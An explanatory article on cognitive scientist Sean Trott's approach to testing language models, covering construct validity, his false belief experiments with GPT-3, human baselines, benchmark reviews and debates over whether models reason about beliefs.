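# Sean Trott on how to test what language models can do

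## What does Trott say a claim about a model's abilities needs?

Sean Trott is a cognitive scientist who uses methods psychologists developed for people to study large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He earned his doctorate at UC San Diego in 2022 and later taught there. He is now an assistant professor of psychology at Rutgers University–Newark, where he directs the Language, Cognition, and Computation Lab. He also writes a newsletter called The Counterfactual.

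An LLM learns to predict words from a very large body of text, and picks up a surprising range of skills in the process. People describe these skills as they would a person's, saying that the model reasons, understands, or can tell what somebody else believes. The evidence is usually a test score. Trott asks what must be true for that score to support the description.

### Constructs and construct validity

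Psychologists call reasoning and understanding constructs, meaning abilities or traits that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from behaviour. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be read off a tape measure. Skill at driving is also a construct. An examiner watches a learner drive for half an hour and infers how the learner will drive for decades. That inference may be sound, but if the examiner used the same route every week, a learner could pass by rehearsing it, and the test would then measure how well the learner remembered the route.

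Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct. For example, learners who pass a road test should also get good reports from their instructors. Predictive validity is success in forecasting behaviour outside the test, so learners who pass should have fewer accidents in the years that follow. Discriminant validity means that the result does not track something the test isn't meant to measure, such as how calm the learner is around strangers.

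### The study of language models

Trott applied this vocabulary to language models in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (2023), an essay he wrote a few months after ChatGPT came out, when newspapers were reporting that it had passed medical and law exams. LLM-ology is his name for the study of how LLMs work. The name comes from "BERT-ology", a half-joking label for research on BERT, a 2018 language model that did very well on the standard tests of its day, though nobody could quite explain why.

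Trott argues that finding out what a language model can do takes research, even though anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in it and calculate its response to any input. Each calculation covers only one input. For example, one can work out whether BERT rates "sugar" above "salt" to fill the blank after "I like my coffee with cream and", but the result doesn't show how the model treats sentences of this kind in general. Trott says an explanation has to compress, as a map does, because a map that reproduced its territory atom by atom would be useless.

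Trott divides the field into behaviourist and internalist work. Behaviourist work gives a model carefully chosen inputs and studies its outputs, either the text or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This is closest to cognitive psychology. Internalist work examines the model's internal states while it processes an input, and is closer to neuroscience. One of Trott's examples is a 2019 study by Ian Tenney and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on successive layers of BERT to find out what information it could recover from each. The classifier could recover parts of speech from the early layers, but relied more on later layers to match a pronoun to the noun it stands for. Trott sees the two approaches as complementary because a researcher can use the first to chart what a model does and the second to look for the mechanism.

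### Three requirements and a screenshot

The essay's complaint is mainly about loose behaviourist work, and especially the chatbot transcripts that were then filling social media. Done well, Trott writes, LLM-ology requires researchers to:

1. be explicit about which capability they think they are measuring;
2. justify the instrument, that is, explain why this is the right way to measure that capability;
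3. scope the claim, so that it covers only the inferences and generalisations they are entitled to draw.

Trott does not expect everyone to agree on the answers. He thinks the questions will come up whether or not anyone asks them, because "you can't escape construct validity". He used that phrase again that year as the title of a separate post.

Suppose, then, that someone posts a screenshot in which a chatbot solves a hard riddle, and announces that general intelligence has arrived. A week later someone else posts one in which a chatbot extols the benefits of eating crushed glass, and announces that the technology is hopeless. (The riddle is invented. The crushed glass is a real ChatGPT reply that Trott mentions.)

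Neither announcement meets the first requirement. "General intelligence" is not a specific ability that a riddle could reveal. "Hopeless" is just as vague. A model might praise crushed glass because it lacks information about what glass does to a stomach, or because it tends to go along with whatever the user asks for, and these faults have different remedies. Trott suspects the deepest problem is that people rarely state their hypotheses in enough detail for anyone to know what would count as evidence for or against them.

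The instrument is also weak. One riddle is a test with a single item, and the person who posted it chose which reply to share, possibly after getting a dozen dull or wrong ones. The same prompt might get a different answer the second time. The riddle and its solution may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the chatbot is like the learner who rehearsed the route.

The screenshot establishes that this model, given this prompt on this occasion, produced this text. Trott allows that a single demonstration can settle a hypothesis if the hypothesis is narrow enough, and some narrow hypotheses matter a good deal. If a company had promised that its chatbot would never recommend eating glass, one screenshot of it doing so would refute the promise. The screenshot would not show how often the chatbot gives such advice, let alone how competent it is at medicine or anything else.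 Trott faults both enthusiasts and sceptics for basing large claims on such small pieces of evidence.

Still, Trott does not want to dismiss the screenshots. He counts them as behaviourist LLM-ology because he finds it very hard to distinguish them from published experiments, which also give a model an input and examine its output. He is also on record as a "duck tester", someone who judges a system by its behaviour, though he accepts that this view has problems. An odd exchange can be interesting and even informative, and the natural next step is to ask what ability it might involve and build a proper test.

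Meeting the three requirements does not guarantee a right answer, even in research on people. Trott points out that cognitive scientists cannot be sure that their constructs, such as working memory or theory of mind (the ability to reason about other people's mental states), match the real divisions of the mind. The requirements also don't specify how much evidence is enough. They do make a claim definite enough to argue about, which most of the screenshots did not.

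### Toaster ovens, and the charge that it is too hard

Some critics doubt that testing language models' abilities is worthwhile, however carefully researchers do it. Apart from the worry that models change too fast for findings to last, Trott considers two objections at some length.

On the first view, an LLM is a tool that people built to do a job, not a "natural kind" that exists independently of human purposes, and nobody experiments on toaster ovens to learn about the world. Trott agrees that LLMs are artefacts but thinks the toaster oven is a bad comparison, because people understand toaster ovens and designed them from known principles. If someone had made the first one by connecting wires by accident and finding burnt toast, people would presumably have rushed to find out what was happening. LLMs are in roughly that position. Their makers know the training procedure and, more or less,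 the data, but cannot explain how the behaviour emerges.

This reply is good but limited, because the reason it gives would no longer apply once somebody understood LLMs. Trott has another reason that would still hold. The models he was discussing learned only from text, without a body or built-in knowledge of the world or grammar, so their performance gives a baseline for how much one can learn from language alone. That baseline is relevant to old disputes about people. Noam Chomsky, for instance, held that children hear too little language to explain what they come to know about it, so some of that knowledge must be innate. A model that learned grammar from about as much language as a child hears would weaken that argument.

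Trott has less to say against the charge that understanding LLMs is too difficult. He concedes that the best existing work explains narrow pieces of behaviour and leaves the whole system obscure. Its methods also have problems. For example, a classifier may recover parts of speech from a layer of BERT even if no later layer uses them. He replies partly that cognitive science is open to the same criticism, and people pursue it because minds and brains matter. LLMs matter too, now that so many products contain them. When one of these products goes wrong, someone will need to find out how, and partial tools for doing so are better than none.

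Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes internalist results on higher-level abilities as still fragmentary. Researchers have found mechanisms for addition and for particular objects such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but no robust mapping from a model's internal structure to anything as broad as reasoning. Claims about broad abilities therefore still rest mostly on behavioural tests, which makes the validity of those tests more important.

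### How the tests measure up

Other researchers share Trott's concern. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models, from papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, 32% compared models with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The discussion of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems, comes close to Trott's third requirement. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when its results are interpreted as evidence of "logical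 reasoning".

Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, compares three accounts of what would validate a benchmark, all taken from the theory of psychological testing. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the construct must really exist and must cause the differences in scores, which is hard to establish for an LLM. On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether evidence and background assumptions support a given interpretation and use of a score. Trott's requirements are closest to this account. Freiesleben objects that it offers little help with defining the construct in the first place. The same could be said of Trott's first requirement, which is to name the capability, with no guidance on how to define it.

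Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable tasks. To test reasoning, a researcher would first write down the network. It might say that reasoning is used in tasks such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, that it should rise and fall with working memory, and that it should be independent of emotional intelligence. The researcher would then need benchmarks for the separate tasks, each with its own checks. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the benchmark scores, and the researcher checks whether scores across many models show the expected correlations. If they don't, either the benchmarks are bad or the network is wrong, and there is no rule for telling which, though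 Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first.

This requires far more than Trott asks for, but it is feasible because giving an LLM another forty tests is much easier than giving them to a person. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with scores on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. This counts against the benchmarks less than it seems to, because a model that is better overall will score higher on all of them, and the analysis did not separate out this general factor.

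Their finding about BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, is harder to explain away. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. A developer who cites BBQ accuracy as evidence of fairness may largely be reporting how well the model reasons.

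### Is a single human mind the right comparison?

Freiesleben deliberately takes his network for reasoning from human psychology. He argues that people who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would if it described a person, so the technical meaning should stay close to the ordinary one. He accepts that the network for LLMs may turn out to be different.

Trott also questions a more basic assumption, that the natural counterpart of an LLM is one human being. Behaviourist studies rely on it when they compare a model's answers with those of individual people or their average, and internalist studies do so when they borrow tools from research on single brains. He suspects the assumption arises because LLMs are trained on language, which feels distinctively human, and he wonders whether it is a category error. An LLM might be more like a chorus than a solo, or like a society,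 a fungal network, a physical system passing through different states, or language itself.

He says no more about this, but the choice affects what a test result means. Researchers have tried to measure the political orientation of LLMs, for example. A person's answers to a political questionnaire can reasonably be combined into one score because the person has a more or less settled outlook. If an LLM is a chorus, its average score may not describe any of the voices in it.

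In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) go further and reject the use of human tests on AI. They argue that psychologists calibrated these tests to particular human populations, and that reading a model's score as a human trait is an "ontological error". Trott has not given up human tests. He treats it as an open question, case by case, whether a test that measures some ability in people measures the same ability in a model. The Language, Cognition, and Computation Lab's *Research* page lists the possibility that it does not, which he calls differential construct validity, among current problems.

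## How does he design a test that people and models can both take?

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott and his colleagues gave the same short stories to people and to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and compared their answers. Trott and Cameron Jones contributed equally to the study, which they wrote with Tyler Chang, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen. The journal *Cognitive Science* published it in 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 they used, but Trott and his co-authors have run the same stories on dozens of newer models.

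The study began with a question about people that psychologists disagree on: how much of our ability to reason about others' beliefs is inborn, and how much children learn, particularly from hearing others talk about what somebody thinks or wants. A language model could serve as Trott's baseline for learning from language alone. If GPT-3 could track a character's beliefs, then text can teach at least some of that ability.

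### One story, two versions

Trott and his coauthors used the false belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. The test-taker must predict where a character will look for an object that somebody else has moved.

In one of the stories, Sean stops reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. In the true belief version, Sean watches her move the book from the box to the basket and then goes to the kitchen. In the false belief version, he goes to the kitchen first, and Anna moves the book while he is away. In both versions Sean comes back wanting to read, and the last sentence is missing its final word: "Sean goes to get the book from the".

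The word should be "basket" if Sean saw the move and "box", where he left the book, if he didn't. Trott and his coauthors call this difference the character's knowledge state, and it is the main thing they varied. They needed both versions because somebody who ignores Sean and reports where the book is will say "basket" twice and be right once. Somebody who always says "box" would get full marks on a test made up only of false belief stories.

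### What the controls rule out

The authors wrote new stories because GPT-3's training data, which came from the web, books and Wikipedia, might have included the old ones and their answers. Researchers call this problem data contamination. The new wording prevents it, but the plot is still standard, so GPT-3 could have learned from other examples how such stories usually end. The new stories have also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them.

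There were 12 scenarios with 16 versions of each, which makes 192 passages. The 16 versions come from four two-way choices:

- whether the character saw the move;
- whether the last sentence names the belief ("thinks the book is in the") or only implies it ("goes to get the book from the");
- whether the start location (the box) or the end location (the basket) comes up first in the story;
- which of the two comes up last.

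Each passage also names both places exactly twice. The sweater doesn't affect the plot, but including it lets the passage mention the basket a second time.

The last two choices and the equal counts guard against rules that need no grasp of what Sean knows. Suppose a model always names whichever place it read last. On the 192 passages it would do as follows:

| Knowledge state | Place mentioned last | Right answer | Passages the rule gets right |
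|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | End location | End location | 48 of 48 |
| True belief | Start location | End location | 0 of 48 |
| False belief | Start location | Start location | 48 of 48 |
| False belief | End location | Start location | 0 of 48 |

A model that always picks the last-mentioned location would get 96 out of 192 right, or 50%, the same as chance. If the true belief stories had always mentioned the end location last, and the false belief stories the start location, that model would score 100% and appear to reason very well about what others believe. Mentioning both locations equally often likewise prevents a model from scoring well by picking the one it has read most often.

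GPT-3 favoured whichever place was mentioned first, though Trott and his colleagues found no such effect for the place mentioned last. Because they had balanced the order, this bias should have helped GPT-3 about as often as it hurt.

Using 12 scenarios, and letting the estimated effect of knowledge state vary between them, makes it harder for one or two peculiar stories to produce the overall result. GPT-3 might also assign a higher probability to "box" than to "basket" just because "box" is the more common word, but it would do so in every version of the story, so this cannot explain a difference between versions. Twelve is still a small number, and all twelve scenarios share a plot. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) reused the set in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* and acknowledged that other variants of the task might give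 a different pattern.

Each person read only one passage, since anyone who read several might work out that the trick was to notice who had left the room. GPT-3 also received each passage separately, so it could not learn from one to the next. Trott and his co-authors pre-registered the study, putting their main analyses and their rules for excluding participants on public record in advance. Researchers who skip this step can try several analyses and report whichever gives the most exciting result.

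### Scoring the model

People filled in the blank with a word. For GPT-3, the authors looked up the probability it gave to each of the two places as the next word, and combined the two into a single number, the log odds:

log odds = log p(start location) − log p(end location)

In a made-up example, if the model gives "box" a probability of 0.40 and "basket" 0.10 in the false belief version, the log odds are −0.92 − (−2.30), or about 1.39, using natural logarithms. A positive number means the model gives the start location the higher probability, which is the correct answer in this version.

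The log odds carry more information than a right or wrong mark. Say that in the true belief version the same model gives "box" 0.30 and "basket" 0.20. The log odds are now about 0.41, which is still positive, so its answer is wrong. But they have dropped from 1.39, so the model has responded to the fact that Sean was watching, though not enough to change its answer. Trott and his coauthors call this movement "sensitivity to knowledge state", and their main test of GPT-3 was whether its log odds showed it.

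### What GPT-3 and the people did

GPT-3's log odds were reliably lower when the character had seen the move. GPT-3 was right on 74.5% of the passages, counting whichever of the two places it gave the higher probability as its answer. People were right 82.7% of the time.

The comparison may have been uneven, because people could write any word and GPT-3 had only two options. Trott and his coauthors therefore also had GPT-3 produce the next word itself, and its accuracy hardly changed, at 73.4%. Size made a large difference on this version of the task, and the smallest GPT-3 models did no better than chance. The original 175-billion-parameter model scored 60.4%, well below text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. That gap slightly complicates the claim about language alone, since the best score came from a model that had learned from more than raw text.

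Trott and colleagues then asked whether GPT-3's behaviour could explain people's answers. If people were relying only on the patterns in language that GPT-3 had picked up, its log odds for a passage should contain everything useful for predicting their answers, and knowing whether the character Sean had seen the move would add nothing. But his knowledge state still added a good deal to the prediction after the analysis accounted for the log odds. The researchers conclude that exposure to language can produce some sensitivity to false beliefs, but not all the sensitivity that humans show, at least as far as GPT-3 reflects what can be learned from language.

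Even the positive half of that conclusion should be applied to children with care, because GPT-3 had seen more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard. The paper also leaves open whether GPT-3's sensitivity amounted to reasoning about beliefs.

### Why "thinks" matters

GPT-3 favoured the start location when the last sentence was "Sean thinks the book is in the", but favoured the end location, where the book really was, when it was "Sean goes to get the book from the". Knowledge state affected its log odds under both wordings, but more strongly under the second.

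Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) suggest an explanation in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. "Know" is a factive verb, so someone who says "Sean knows the book is in the basket" takes for granted that it is there. "Think" is non-factive, so Sean can think the book is there and be wrong. A speaker who says "thinks" when they could have said "knows" may therefore be hinting that Sean is mistaken. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. A model could learn the association from text if people tend to write "she thinks" when the belief is doubtful or false.

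The authors reanalyzed the human answers from the earlier study and found that people respond to the hint too, choosing the start location more often after "thinks". This effect was close to the middle of the range for the 41 models they tested. The effect of knowledge state was considerably larger in people than in any of the models. Word statistics might therefore explain why people react to "thinks", but only partly explain their sensitivity to what Sean saw.

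The word "thinks" makes false belief stories easier and true belief stories harder, so a test made up entirely of false belief stories ending in "thinks" would overstate the ability of a model that had learned only to treat the word as a hint. Rivière and colleagues found that the hint can even outweigh the events of the story. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. They changed the ending to ask about the character who moved the item, as in "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Olmo2 13b, one of the best open models on the original task, tended to favour the start location in such cases (here, the garage), although Marta had put the wine in the fridge herself.

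### Which people set the human baseline

The figure of 82.7% comes from 613 people, but the researchers had recruited 1,156 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a dollar each. After completing the story, each participant answered two check questions about where the object was at the start and where it was at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people who got at least one of these wrong, 13 who were not native speakers of English, and 17 who had completed the story with a word that named neither place. In all, they excluded 47% of the sample, which they admit is unusually high.

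The comparison with GPT-3, which scored 74.5%, depends on whether people who failed the checks are excluded. Without them, people's accuracy was about eight points higher than GPT-3's. With them included and only the answers that named neither place left out, people's accuracy was 73.1%, about one point lower than GPT-3's. With no exclusions at all, it was 55.8%.

Trott and colleagues defend the exclusions on several grounds. They had fixed the exclusion rules in advance, whereas the 73.1% comes from an analysis they added later. Mechanical Turk has a known problem with bots and careless workers. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither of the two places, which suggests the people or bots giving them had not read the story properly. Researchers also often assume that typical adults are nearly perfect at this task, which makes 73.1% look too low for people who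 were paying attention.

Calculations from the published percentages support the exclusions. Roughly 270 of the excluded participants completed the story with one of the two places, but only about half of them chose the right one, which is what guessing would produce. Some may have been honest readers who lost track of the story, but as a group they reveal little about how people reason when they have followed it.

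The authors were less strict with GPT-3. It answered both of the same check questions correctly for 86% of the passages, but its score of 74.5% (143 out of 192) includes the passages where it failed a check. Without those, its accuracy could have been anywhere between about 70% and 87%, depending on how many of them it had answered correctly. The exclusions are reasonable, but the eight-point gap is between people who had followed the story and a model that sometimes had not.

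Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found a much higher human baseline in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, where both people and language models scored near-perfectly on the false belief items. Only 5 of 51 people made an error on the newly written items, typically by giving a vague answer such as "in the room". A model that scored 80% would beat the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample, fall just short of the filtered one, and score well below these 51 people. Calling a model "human-level" therefore means little unless researchers also report which people they tested, whom they excluded, and which items they used.

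### One person or a crowd?

Even with a good sample, "human performance" could mean a typical individual's performance or the accuracy of a group's average. The two can differ a lot, because individual errors tend to cancel out in an average. In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) measured this difference for GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, using tasks in which people rate words on a scale. One task was to rate how concrete a word is in a given sense, such as the "bow" of a ship.

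Trott took published average ratings as the standard and collected new ratings from other people. He then averaged the new ratings over larger and larger groups, starting with one person, until the average matched the standard more closely than GPT-4's ratings did. He calls the size of that group the "number needed to beat". It was 2 for judging how related two uses of a word are, 3 for concreteness, between 5 and 8 for iconicity (how much a word sounds like what it means, as "slurp" does), and 11 for how positive or negative a word is.

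On concreteness, GPT-4 did better than about 70% of individual participants but typically worse than the average of any three, so whether it beat people depends on whether it is compared with individuals or groups. The results also depend on how correlation is measured. Under a different measure, one person was enough to match GPT-4 on relatedness, and no group in the study beat it on positive and negative words.

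Here too Trott excluded some participants, including anyone whose ratings had almost no correlation with the published ones. He did this so that data from careless participants would not give GPT-4 an unfair advantage, though removing people who disagree with the standard is also bound to raise the human score. He adds that for some questions, who the participants are matters more than how many there are. His were native English speakers living in the United States, and averaging their ratings hides any differences among them.

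### Letting a model write the test

Writing 192 balanced passages by hand is slow, and a language model could produce thousands in an afternoon. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had models write items for two reading comprehension tests, one of which covers reasoning about negation. These items were often valid by the original guidelines and cost much less to produce, but the items people wrote were harder for language models. A developer who switched to the model-written items could see a model's scores rise even though the model hadn't improved.

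Trott's own evidence concerns ratings, which researchers use to balance their materials, for instance by making sure the words in two conditions are equally concrete. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (2024), he found that GPT-4's ratings often matched the human average as closely as an individual person's did. To reduce the risk that GPT-4 was repeating ratings it had memorised, he included a dataset published after its training and tested others for contamination.

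But GPT-4's errors were systematic. It rated opposites such as "win" and "defeat" as more similar than people did, and it rated unrelated senses of a word, such as a red cape and a rocky cape, as too closely related. Averaging more of its ratings would not remove these errors, and a researcher who used the ratings to balance a test would build the errors into the materials. Trott therefore wants to use models to supplement human ratings, with enough human data to check the models against. Without that check, he warns, datasets may "drift" towards the models' statistical biases.

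## What does passing or failing such a test show?

GPT-3's partial success on the false belief task left open whether it reasons about beliefs. Trott and colleagues describe three ways to interpret such a result, two of which Trott had named in a 2022 essay.

### Three readings of a pass

The duck test is named after the saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is a duck. On this view, a system that behaves as if it tracks beliefs does track them, at least to some degree. The best argument for this view is consistency. Psychologists have used false belief tasks to argue that infants and great apes can represent what others believe, and supporters of the duck test see no reason to accept such evidence for a chimpanzee but reject it for a program. GPT-3's lower score would then indicate a less developed form of the human ability.

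Deciding what counts as a pass is difficult. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott asks how many tasks a model must pass, and whether it has to match the average person or beat them. He suspects many answers will feel arbitrary. A model can also pass because of a flaw in the test. BERT once did well on a test of inference because certain words in the questions gave the answers away, and its score fell to chance when researchers removed those words.

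Axiomatic rejection is the view that language models cannot reason about minds, whatever their scores, because they lack something necessary for it, such as a body or a social life. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for example, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn what it means. One merit of this view is that it allows for a system that gives all the right answers without understanding any of them. But if models can't have the ability, then any test a model passes is a bad test of it, and psychologists may have to stop using that test on people too. The view also means that no behaviour could ever be evidence that a model has the ability.

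Differential construct validity is the view that a test may be valid for people but not for models. Trott and colleagues attribute roughly this position to Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, in his reply to Michal Kosinski of Stanford. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski gave 11 models 40 tasks. Each task had a false belief story, three true belief controls and reversed versions of all four, and a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve it. The older and smaller models solved none, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models.

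Ullman answered that someone can deny that models have theory of mind and still think the tests are valid for people, because people judge intelligence partly by the process behind the behaviour. A test can work for one group but not another. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody would use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to measure a child's intelligence.

Somebody who takes this view has to show that models and people solve the task differently, and say how much difference matters. Defining belief reasoning by behaviour alone may credit too many systems with it, while requiring the human process may exclude a mind just because it is built differently. Another problem, which Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) raise in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, is that people also pick up statistical patterns in language, so if a test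 can be passed by exploiting them, people may be passing it that way too.

The 2023 paper endorses none of the three readings. Trott is less neutral in his essay, where he describes himself as "more of a duck tester at heart" because he thinks scientific claims should be testable. In a later post, *Language models and the ineffable*, he concedes a good deal to the other side. Any test for a text-only model has to consist of language going in and language coming out, and one can imagine a system that passes by looking up each answer in an enormous table, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. Trott does not think the uncertainty this creates can be eliminated. He still recommends stress tests, which are altered versions of a task that a system with the ability should also pass, because a shortcut that works on the original may fail on the variants.

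### The argument from animal minds

Researchers who study apes have had this dispute for decades. A chimpanzee that acts as though it knows what a rival can see may only be reacting to something visible, such as the direction of the rival's head. Every experiment has to give the chimpanzee something to observe, so a critic can always say that it responded to what it observed without thinking about the rival's mind. Critics call this the "logical problem".

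Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, replies that the problem is a version of a general sceptical puzzle called the theoretician's dilemma. If an unobservable state only connects one observation to another, a sceptic can always leave it out and connect the observations directly. The same argument applies to any unobservable state, including other people's beliefs, so psychologists don't need to solve the dilemma before they can have evidence about apes.

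Researchers can vary the situations they observe. Suppose a chimpanzee treats its rival as unable to see when the rival's eyes are closed, when a barrier is in the way, and when the rival has turned its head. These situations look quite different, but in all of them the rival can't see. A critic could propose a separate rule for each, but the single explanation, that the chimpanzee recognizes when its rival can't see, becomes more attractive as the list grows.

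Trott and his co-authors want to test language models in the same way. If a model behaves as though it attributes beliefs across many experiments with varied materials, they would credit it with the ability, provided we would credit people with it on the same evidence. This is still a duck test, though a much more demanding one. Passing it would not persuade anyone who rules out the ability in advance.

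The strategy works best for a narrow ability, such as keeping track of who saw what. Theory of mind is much broader, and Trott and colleagues note that people's scores on different tests of it often don't correlate with each other or predict how they behave socially. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) is more positive about the false belief task, citing evidence that links it to real abilities such as detecting lies. If the doubts about these tests are justified, people may not have a single ability called theory of mind, so uneven scores might not mean that a model lacks an ability people have.

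### Six tasks for GPT-3

Jones, Trott and Bergen applied the strategy in EPITOME, a set of six tasks that psychologists had designed for people. They compared human answers with those of text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model from the false belief study. One task, on what "some" implies, had two versions.

| Task | What the test-taker has to do | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predict where a character will look for an object | 74% | 83% |
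| Recursive mindreading | Follow beliefs about beliefs, up to seven levels deep | 73% | 85% |
| Short story | Explain the feelings of a couple in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | Explain why a character says something untrue or sarcastic | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect request | Decide whether a remark is a request, given what the speaker knows | 50% | 62% |
| Scalar implicature, "some" | Decide whether "some" means "not all", given what the speaker has checked | 25% | 56% |
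| Scalar implicature, numbers | Do the same when the speaker gives a number | 45% | 72% |

GPT-3's accuracy was not significantly different from people's on the short story, the strange stories and the indirect requests. But the indirect requests show that this doesn't always mean GPT-3 did the task the way people did. In one story, someone says "it's cold in here" when the heater is broken. This may be a request to turn the heater on if the speaker doesn't know it's broken, but it is probably just a complaint if they do. GPT-3 classified every remark as a request and so scored 50%. That was not significantly different from the human score, even though people took account of what the speaker knew and GPT-3 showed no reliable sign of doing so.

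GPT-3's advantage on the short story task may have come from reading comprehension in general. It explained the characters' feelings better than 73% of the participants, but it had also answered all the ordinary comprehension questions correctly. Among the 55 people who had done the same, its score was about average.

Tests of recursive mindreading provide better evidence that a model has difficulty with minds in particular. The questions are about what Anne knows about what Bob believes about what Charlie saw, and so on. GPT-3's accuracy began to fall after four levels and was no better than chance beyond five, while people stayed above chance at all seven. GPT-3's accuracy didn't fall on control questions with the same nesting but no mental states, such as a chain of family relationships.

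Jones and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They conclude that GPT-3 made errors that would be surprising in anything with a general and robust theory of mind. GPT-3 is an early model, though, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that large commercial models have since performed about as well as adults in such tests.

### Following a model through training

You can't tell from a finished model's score how the model came to pass the test, so Rivière and colleagues ran the 192 false belief passages on copies of models that their developers had saved at intervals during training. They used two open model families. The Pythia models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters and were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

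The Pythia models stayed around chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its large amount of training text. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only towards the end of the main phase of training. Improvement seems to require both a larger model and more training text, although the two families were also trained on different text. The larger models probably didn't improve by memorizing the test items, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and ruled out that it contained these scenarios.

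Late in training, OLMo 2 13B suddenly got better at false belief stories that end "goes to get the wine from the". At about the same time, it got worse at true belief stories that end "thinks the wine is in the", which should be easier because the character has seen everything the reader has. Both changes are shifts towards the place where the wine was at the start. Such a shift can't be the whole explanation, since a model that ignored what the character saw would get exactly half of the balanced set right.

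Rivière and colleagues also tested what they call situation modelling, or keeping track of the plain facts of a story. They added endings such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" and "The person who moved the wine to the fridge was". OLMo 2 13B generally learned to complete these earlier than the belief questions, and completed them more accurately.

One would expect this order if the false belief task measures reasoning about beliefs. To work out that David wrongly thinks the wine is in the garage, a reader has to keep track of where the wine was and where it went. If the model could report David's beliefs before it could report where the wine was, one would suspect that it was using a shortcut. But the order is fairly weak support, because a model that relied on shortcuts might also learn the facts first, since the story more or less states where the wine is, while David's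 belief has to be inferred.

The stress tests produced less encouraging results. Asked who had put the wine in the garage, OLMo 2 13B favoured Marta over David, and it made this kind of error throughout training. Rewording the questions didn't help. The word "thinks" only partly explained why the model misjudged Marta's beliefs. What David had seen also mattered, because the model gave a higher probability to *Marta* looking in the garage when he had missed the move.

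This counts against the test's validity because Marta's case should be the easy one. A reader who understands why David is wrong knows that Marta moved the wine, and so can't think she expects to find it in the garage. The model may have learned that a character's absence makes the start location more likely, without properly connecting the absence to that character. That rule would raise its score on the original task, where the question is always about David. Rivière and colleagues say the pattern could reflect "a collection of overlapping sensitivities" rather than a unified ability.

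Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, similarly demand coherence. They argue that theory of mind is supposed to be a causal model that links mental states to behaviour, and that benchmarks do not test for such a model.

The case against OLMo 2 has a gap, however, because Rivière and colleagues put the new questions only to models. "Marta thinks the wine is in the" is an odd way to end a story in which David has just come home wanting the wine, and some people might have trouble with it too. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same problem with "thinks" in a wider set of models. They add that the word could be interfering with genuine belief reasoning, so the errors don't prove that the models lack it.

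### What Ullman's alterations found

An interpretation of a test result is inflationary if it credits a model with more ability than the evidence supports, and deflationary if it credits the model with less. Failures encourage deflationary interpretations. Ullman (2023) reported the best-known failures in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, after making small changes to Kosinski's stories.

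In one of Kosinski's stories, Anna finds a container full of ice cream labeled "jam". She has never seen it before, and she is delighted when she reads the label. The correct answer to what she loves eating is jam, because that is what she believes she has found. Ullman made the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, so the answer should change, but GPT-3.5 gave "jam" a probability of 95%.

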